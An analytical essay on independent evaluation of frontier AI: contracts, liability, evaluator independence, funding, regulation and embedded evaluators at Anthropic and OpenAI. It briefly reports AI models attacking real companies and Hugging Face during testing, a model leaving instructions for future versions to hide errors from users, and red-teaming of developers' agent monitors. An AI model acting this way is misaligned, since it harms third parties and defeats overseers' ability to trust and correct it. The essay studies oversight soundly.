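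The victims of an incident most need a warning, but they have no contract with anyone involved. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to seek agreements that require model providers and evaluation companies to notify them when an incident reaches them from a vendor's environment. Most victims won't have sought such an agreement, so the testing contract should name who will contact them and set a deadline. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July.

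### Who pays for the damage

Nobody has settled who is liable when a model attacks a third party during a test. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, asked who is ultimately responsible if an autonomous agent causes harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular didn't answer Martin's questions about possible lawsuits or contact with the police. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so at least one authority is investigating an in-house case.

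A contract can divide the cost of any harm between the developer and the contractor, but it generally can't take away a victim's right to sue either of them. The fairest division makes each party pay for what it controlled, so the contractor pays if it departed from the agreed settings, and the developer pays if it approved internet access, switched off safeguards without saying so, or ignored a warning.

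The amount of liability matters as well, because a low cap would recreate the incentive to cut costs that Hart and colleagues describe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper isolation check costs $2,000 and that skipping it adds a 1% chance of an accident causing $5 million of damage. Skipping the check then causes $50,000 of damage on average. If the contract caps the contractor's liability at $100,000, the contractor would pay only $1,000 of that on average, so it saves money by skipping the check. The cap would have to exceed $200,000 before doing the check saved the contractor money.

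Unlimited liability would solve the incentive problem but could drive out small nonprofits. A developer could instead pay for their insurance, or accept most of the liability itself and insist on attending the checks. It can also make payment depend on a signed record of each check, which gives even a contractor with little money a reason to carry out the checks.

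## Independence: who chooses, pays and publishes

A good contract can make an outside tester careful but not independent. A firm that isolates its test environment perfectly may still depend on the developer for its next job and may know which results the developer hopes to see.

When a developer calls an evaluation "external", a reader should find out who selected the evaluator, who paid, who set the scope, and who controlled publication.

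### Four tests of independence

A developer that can choose its evaluator can choose a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one credit rating agency would go to another. Choosing which report to publish can also distort the results, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of being able to publish one that misses the flaw.

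Payment can affect an evaluator's independence mostly through the prospect of future work. Even an evaluator that has already been paid may want next year's contract or hope to sell the developer something else. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI evaluators likewise shouldn't sell advice or fixes to the companies they evaluate.

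Outsiders can write tasks for a test without controlling its design, so readers can easily misjudge who set the scope. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute created tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Kenyan staff received credit as co-authors, but that doesn't mean they could have changed what the exercise measured.

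An evaluator with no right to publish has to rely on the developer to disclose bad news. Kalkar and colleagues would let the developer respond to findings and dispute them but not suppress them, and unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record. They would also let an evaluator conclude that it had too little evidence to judge. Otherwise, a developer could get a passing result by withholding information.

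A contractor can easily fail all four tests. For example, a developer might choose a firm from several bidders to grade a model's answers about pathogens, pay it per transcript, supply the prompts and the rubric, and own the results under a confidentiality agreement. The developer could then truthfully write in its system card that external experts graded the answers. The grading might be excellent, but the firm would be no freer than an employee to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

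The table applies the tests to typical arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contract graders | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Specialist firm under contract | Developer | Developer | Both, by negotiation | Depends on the contract |
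| Nonprofit with voluntary access | Both must agree | Mostly donors | Mostly the evaluator | Depends on the access agreement |
| Government institute | Government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Mostly the institute | Mostly the institute |
| Evaluator assigned by a pooled fund | Fund administrator | Developers, through a levy | Evaluator, subject to approval | Evaluator and an oversight body |

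An evaluator can do well on all four tests and still depend on the developer for access to models. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a cooperative relationship with a developer to see its future models, which puts implicit pressure on them to avoid findings that could end that relationship. Government institutes are vulnerable too. Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access had partial independence at most.

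### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment with pollution audits shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its air and water emissions, and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what would happen if plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

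The normal system had several formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

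The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- **Pay from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit.
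- **Back-checks.** Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

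Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles in the air, but 59% of the back-checks were over the limit. In addition, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard.

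The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the improvement, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far over the limit. The share of readings that met the standard barely changed.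 The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the package contributed, because they introduced most of it at once. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They followed it for only two years, and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. J-PAL, a research network to which all four researchers belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator made random assignment compulsory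 in 2015.

### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently depending on who chose and paid them, and the auditors who filed false reports had certificates. An AI developer or regulator therefore can't count on an evaluator's reputation or certificate to make up for a bad contract.

Suspiciously low prices also matter. If a developer pays for much less time than a proper evaluation needs, readers can guess, even without seeing a transcript, that the evaluation wasn't thorough. They should still look at how the evaluator handled the shortage. SecureBio disclosed that it had been short of time with GPT-6 Astra, whereas auditors in Gujarat apparently invented readings.

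More honest audits changed what plants did because the regulator was prepared to act on them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Few AI evaluators report to anyone with that kind of power, so an honest evaluation may not lead the developer to change anything.

Back-checks are harder in AI than in water testing, where a second technician can sample the same outlet ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator can rerun a fixed test on the same checkpoint, but two honest searches for jailbreaks may find different things. Paying evaluators for accuracy therefore suits only tests whose results can be checked. Kalkar and colleagues also advise against paying evaluators more for finding more failures. Such payments work well for bounty hunters, whose only job is to find flaws, but they could bias an evaluator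 who also has to judge how safe the model is.

The biggest obstacle to copying Gujarat is the small number of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated safety evaluators probably employed only a few hundred people full-time. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. These people also specialise in different risks, so a random draw for a biology evaluation might include only two or three organisations. If one has taken a grant from the developer and another is busy, there may be nobody left to choose.

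Evaluators in a small field may also think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that many evaluators move in the same professional and social circles as developers' staff and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. Assigning evaluators at random can't correct for a risk that everyone on the list overlooks.

One advantage of a small market is that everyone soon hears about bad work. Duflo and colleagues say that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to do good work when the market is concentrated. But they add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets need oversight to keep reporting reliable.

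They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where it takes time to learn a client's business. AI evaluators have a lot to learn about each developer's systems, so a regulator could keep a list of security-checked evaluators for each type of risk and assign one to a developer for two or three years. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting the developer object only if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. This wouldn't help where only one evaluator is on the list, as with American nuclear secrets. In such cases, the developer can do more for independence by giving up control over scope and publication.

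### Where the money can come from

Developers' fees are the easiest funding to arrange, and they grow with the number of models that need testing, but they are also the most likely to influence the result. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the rated companies paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A contract can reduce this pressure by fixing the fee in advance, paying it whatever the result, and running long enough that one unwelcome report doesn't end the relationship. Other income also matters, since an evaluator can afford to lose a developer that provides 5% of its money but probably not one that provides 60%.

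An evaluator funded by donations has no paying client. METR refused payment for its inquiry into OpenAI's agents, and its funding commitments in 2026 came to about $71 million. An evaluator with that much support can reject bad terms, but few others can raise that much. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a field that needs to grow. Donors may also have strong views about AI or investments in it, so evaluators should disclose who funds them.

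Government budgets can pay for larger teams. The UK AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff when Brundage and colleagues described it, while its American counterpart had far fewer resources. Public money makes an institute less dependent on developers but more dependent on ministers, who may be trying to attract investment from the same companies. Kalkar and colleagues mention political shifts and government salary caps as reasons to consider placing the body that oversees evaluators outside government. Salary caps also make it harder to staff evaluation teams, because developers compete for the same people.

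A pooled levy comes closest to the Gujarat design. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make companies pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern it. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting detailed plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among the plans that were good enough. It would pay evaluators as they completed each stage, whatever they found. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

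There are precedents for companies funding independent review of their own work. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't take the money back, but because the arrangement is voluntary, the board depends on Meta to add more when that runs out.

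A voluntary fund for AI would have the same weakness. The Tech Policy Press article proposes that developers pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. The fund could start quickly because it needs no legislation. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, so someone else would have to choose the evaluators.

A levy wouldn't have to be large. Six developers sharing a budget the size of the UK institute's would pay £11 million each. Brundage and colleagues agree that even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing, but they don't recommend any one funding model because there is so little evidence about the alternatives. They see some promise in having insurers pay, since insurers have strong financial reasons to want the risk assessed accurately.

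### The AEF-1 standard

While governments consider new ways of paying for evaluations, evaluators have tried to agree on the minimum terms they need. METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its AEF-1 standard sets out the conditions for a credible independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises them as follows:

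- **Access.** The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- **Resources.** It has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Analytic autonomy.** It decides the scope and methods, and how to present the results.
- **Transparency.** It is open about its methods.

Kalkar and colleagues also endorse the standard's rule on conflicts of interest. People should not take part in evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it.

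These conditions give the evaluator control over scope, but they don't stop a developer from choosing which evaluator to invite. AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could work under ideal conditions one year and get no access the next. It is voluntary, and it reflects what evaluators want because they wrote it.

Still, if most qualified evaluators refuse to work on terms worse than AEF-1's, developers would gain less by shopping around. A developer that wants to show good faith can write AEF-1's conditions into its contract and publish a list of those it met. Readers can also check an evaluation against the conditions when a system card describes it as independent.

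### What independence employees can have

An in-house team can't be independent in who chooses and pays it, and it usually needs permission to publish. It can still have some independence from colleagues who want to release the model. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a single credit rating agency, in which an internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team. The size of the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. This is limited evidence from another industry, but it suggests that keeping evaluators away from commercial work can improve their judgement even within the same company.

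The independence of an AI company's in-house testing team depends largely on whom it reports to. If the head of testing reports to the executive in charge of a launch, that executive controls the team's budget and promotions, and decides whether anyone more senior hears about a problem. A team that reports to a board committee can raise problems without going through the launch executive. The board should also fix the team's budget for the year, so that nobody can cut it in the weeks before a release.

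Individual evaluators need protection if they disagree with their managers. A developer could let any evaluator attach a written objection to the results, and require whoever makes the release decision to answer it in writing. It should forbid managers from punishing people who object, and promise not to use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting a serious danger to a regulator.

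An outsider can get some idea of whether these protections work by asking how many objections staff filed in the past year and whether any delayed a release. If a company has tested dozens of models and nobody has ever objected, staff may not trust the procedure. But even a well-protected team mainly helps the developer make better decisions. The board has a financial interest in the model too, so the public still has reason to want an outsider's opinion.

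### What the rules now require

Few rules require outside evaluation so far. The table gives their status as of October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Does it require outside evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Applies to companies that choose to sign | Yes, if the company can find qualified evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers |
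| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No, but it creates a state designation for independent evaluators |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026, with registration by 2029 | No, but AI auditors must register with the state |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Only as a voluntary commitment |

Companies have good reason to sign the EU Code, because regulators presume that signatories who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues report that most leading developers had signed by January 2026, but that Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The Code's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator is understandable in such a small field, but it could reward a developer for starting its search late. The Code also calls for developers to give evaluators appropriate access, but it doesn't explain what that means in practice.

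Illinois has the strictest requirement of the five. Its auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier developers, but the law names no body to approve them, according to the summary by Kalkar and colleagues. If "financially independent" means that auditors can't get most of their income from developers' fees, somebody else will have to pay for the audits. If it only means that they can't own shares in developers, Illinois could end up with a system much like Gujarat's old one, in which companies choose and pay their own auditors.

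California's two laws deal with who is qualified to evaluate AI. To earn the state's designation, an organisation has to demonstrate its expertise and independence and document its methods. This should help buyers avoid incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still pick the most lenient designated evaluator. Connecticut is piloting a scheme that lets a company use a successful verification as supporting evidence in a civil case. That could persuade companies to volunteer for verification, though it also gives them another reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

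The White House accord is the weakest of the five because companies can abandon it without breaking any law. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The board committee could strengthen in-house evaluators if they report to it directly. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this kind of self-regulation risks devaluing independent verification.

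Congress may go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by federally licensed evaluators. It had not become law by October. Developers covered by the Illinois law should start looking for an auditor well before 2028, since they will all need one in the same year.

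## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

An evaluator with secure funding and the right to publish can still miss a danger if the developer shows it only a finished model. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, so they can also examine how the company trains, uses and monitors its models. They share the in-house team's offices and many of its systems, but they work for another organisation and are supposed to reach their own conclusions.

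### What testers can't see from outside

Most outside testers of frontier models have worked through a software interface, sending prompts to a checkpoint shortly before its release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026) argue that this approach misses risks that depend on what happens inside the developer. Their paper, led by the policy research group GovAI, concentrates on companies' use of AI in their own research and operations. A tester who only queries a model can't tell whether the company monitors the agents doing that work, or whether anybody reads the alerts. Before the Hugging Face attack, for instance, no outsider could have learned from prompting a model that OpenAI's monitors didn't cover the evaluations involved.

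Training is also hard to see from outside. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions during training that told future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might never have learned of this. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, says outsiders need this kind of access to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

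A developer could send some of this material to outsiders, but it can protect secrets better on its own premises. Evaluators on site can also ask the engineer who built the system about unexpected results, as an employee would.

Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The law gives many of those inspectors a right to enter, whereas AI developers invite their evaluators and negotiate what they may see.

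### Three small trials

METR ran the first trial at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The next trial was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR staff and a Redwood Research employee working for METR spent six days in OpenAI's offices, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. They reconstructed how the agents had behaved, but Charnock and colleagues report that the team couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The team also had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

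OpenAI hosted a separate test of its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They too found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public received only a broad summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI redacted.

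These trials are evidence against keeping all attack research in-house. Twice, one or two outsiders found weaknesses in a developer's defences within three weeks. However, both companies had chosen a narrow target in advance, so the trials don't show whether an outside team could find a problem the developer hadn't thought to investigate.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI now offer

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". The details were harder to agree on. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said both companies sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open during them.

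The table compares the closest arrangement at each company. The Anthropic terms come from CNA and from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. The OpenAI terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the blogger Zvi's quotations of the agreement's published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
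|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can use | Code, data, training runs and checkpoints relevant to the agreed questions |
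| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds because sharing it is infeasible, insecure or a risk to intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions |
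| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can contest them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after that review. Until then, Anthropic could block an unwelcome finding, so SecureBio doesn't count as an independent evaluator for this job, even though it is an independent organisation.

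OpenAI signed agreements with three other organisations besides Apollo Research. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitors if the two sides can agree on the scope. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and plans a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to Zvi, Transluce won't be able to publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

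The most unusual part of Apollo's agreement is its attestation rule. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's claim.

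There is a reasonable case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken and evaluators shouldn't publish office rumours. But evaluators often learn about things nobody recorded by talking to employees, and the rule lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about them. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would at least let employees speak without a manager knowing what they said.

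### How much METR has been able to publish

The first reports suggest that wider access leads to more redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But they based the review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had fairly little confidential information to disclose.

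Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen far more information for this assessment. It reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

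METR also describes Anthropic's right as covering "any non-public information", which sounds much broader than the narrowly defined redactions in the October announcement. CNA reports that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News reports that Anthropic can ask METR to remove them. Both could be true, but a developer writing its own agreement should list what an evaluator can't see separately from what it can't publish, because the evaluator may need to see something it can never publish.

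Heavy redaction leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another competent team might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't check this. Still, the redacted report is more useful to them than an unredacted one by someone who had seen only the public model, because they know that a group outside the company has examined the evidence, and METR has told them how much of it was redacted.

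### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

OpenAI's current terms give outside assessors much less access than employees have. Assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator can ask for a document only if it knows or guesses that the document exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

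OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Altman promised more. OpenAI's announcement offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" and connects the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi notes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

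He also argues that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap may matter more than the missing Slack access. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators largely to verify that developers do what they say, and a study of one training run can't establish that for the whole company.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the scope. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

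Without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell who is right. The published terms restricted Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, so OpenAI may have had some basis for a narrow reading. But the terms also provided for an examination of training, evaluations and internal use, which is hard to reconcile with a review limited to one part of one model's training. An agreement needs to name someone other than the developer to settle such disagreements. Otherwise the developer can narrow the scope after taking credit for the announcement. Apollo had at least negotiated the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, and the dispute supports its view that this right is essential.

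### Whether six people can examine a whole company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that access to everything an employee sees gives six people far more to read than they can manage. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but large banks have teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, and decades of experience with the process.

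Krell is right that METR can't cover everything. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 200 internal projects worth examining, that three have a serious hidden problem, and that the evaluators have time for 20. If they choose at random, they will miss all three problems about 73% of the time.

Staff who are free to talk can direct evaluators to the projects that worry people most, so evaluators don't have to choose at random. A small team therefore depends more on conversations and message channels than a large one, and the restrictions on Apollo's team probably hampered it more than you would guess from comparing headcounts. The possibility of an inspection can also make a company more careful about projects that evaluators never inspect, but only if the evaluators decide where to look and don't announce their choice far in advance.

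A six-person team is also a large increase over earlier efforts. METR's first trial at Anthropic took about 15 working days, while Apollo's six people will provide about 500 over four months at OpenAI. Embedding much larger teams would be difficult at present, because six people are already a substantial share of METR's or Apollo's staff, and placing a team that size at each of five developers would take 30. Krell suggests that the number of embedded evaluators should rise as models become more capable, but this would require training many more evaluators, which takes longer than signing an agreement.

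### Evaluators with other business at stake

Anthropic also plans to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on evaluations, adversarial testing and checks that models behave as intended. Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude. According to the newsletter Newsroom Test, it is one of six large consulting firms in the Claude Partner Network, which Anthropic launched with a $100 million commitment. The network ranks members by how many customers they have helped start using Claude and how many certified staff they have. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, Accenture might have more trouble selling its services to customers who want help adopting Claude.

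An evaluator with this conflict can still be honest, and a large consultancy has other clients and a reputation to protect, though reputation didn't keep the pollution auditors in Gujarat honest. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling advice or fixes to the company they evaluate, but that rule might not cover this case, because Accenture earns its money from customers who use Anthropic's product. The conflict-of-interest clause should therefore also cover income from reselling or installing the developer's models.

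Faculty could still do useful work as a contractor, for example by running fixed tests. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Unless Anthropic publishes terms that give Faculty control over the scope and conclusions of its evaluations, readers should treat Faculty's results as contracted work.

OpenAI says the findings from its collaboration with Goodfire are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The collaboration may well improve OpenAI's training runs, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as outside scrutiny.

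### The OpenAI dismissals

Embedded evaluators also need employees to feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing. The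 Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes both accounts and Wang's warning that others who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI gives a different explanation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it had told the researchers what the further breach was.

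The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, but it generally keeps employment matters private, so its silence doesn't prove much. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief evaluators could break a rule while doing it. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. METR was still among the four organisations that signed in November, though with a narrower task than it wanted.

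Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the remaining staff may now be less willing to talk to evaluators. A developer can reduce that risk by telling employees in writing what they may share with an embedded team, and by promising not to discipline anyone for an honest answer within those limits. If the developer suspects someone has exceeded the limits, a board committee should review the case before a manager acts. The evaluators should also be able to report publicly if staff stop talking to them.

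### When evaluators come to think like their hosts

Working closely with a company's researchers makes embedded evaluators well informed, but it may also make them less critical. After months together, they may adopt the researchers' assumptions about which risks matter, or hesitate to embarrass colleagues they like. Some may hope for a job at the company, since developers and evaluators recruit from the same small field.

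So far, METR has not endorsed all of its host's conclusions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. It is encouraging that METR reached that view after extensive access to private data. However, it published the review only three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement, and sympathy for a host would probably take longer to develop.

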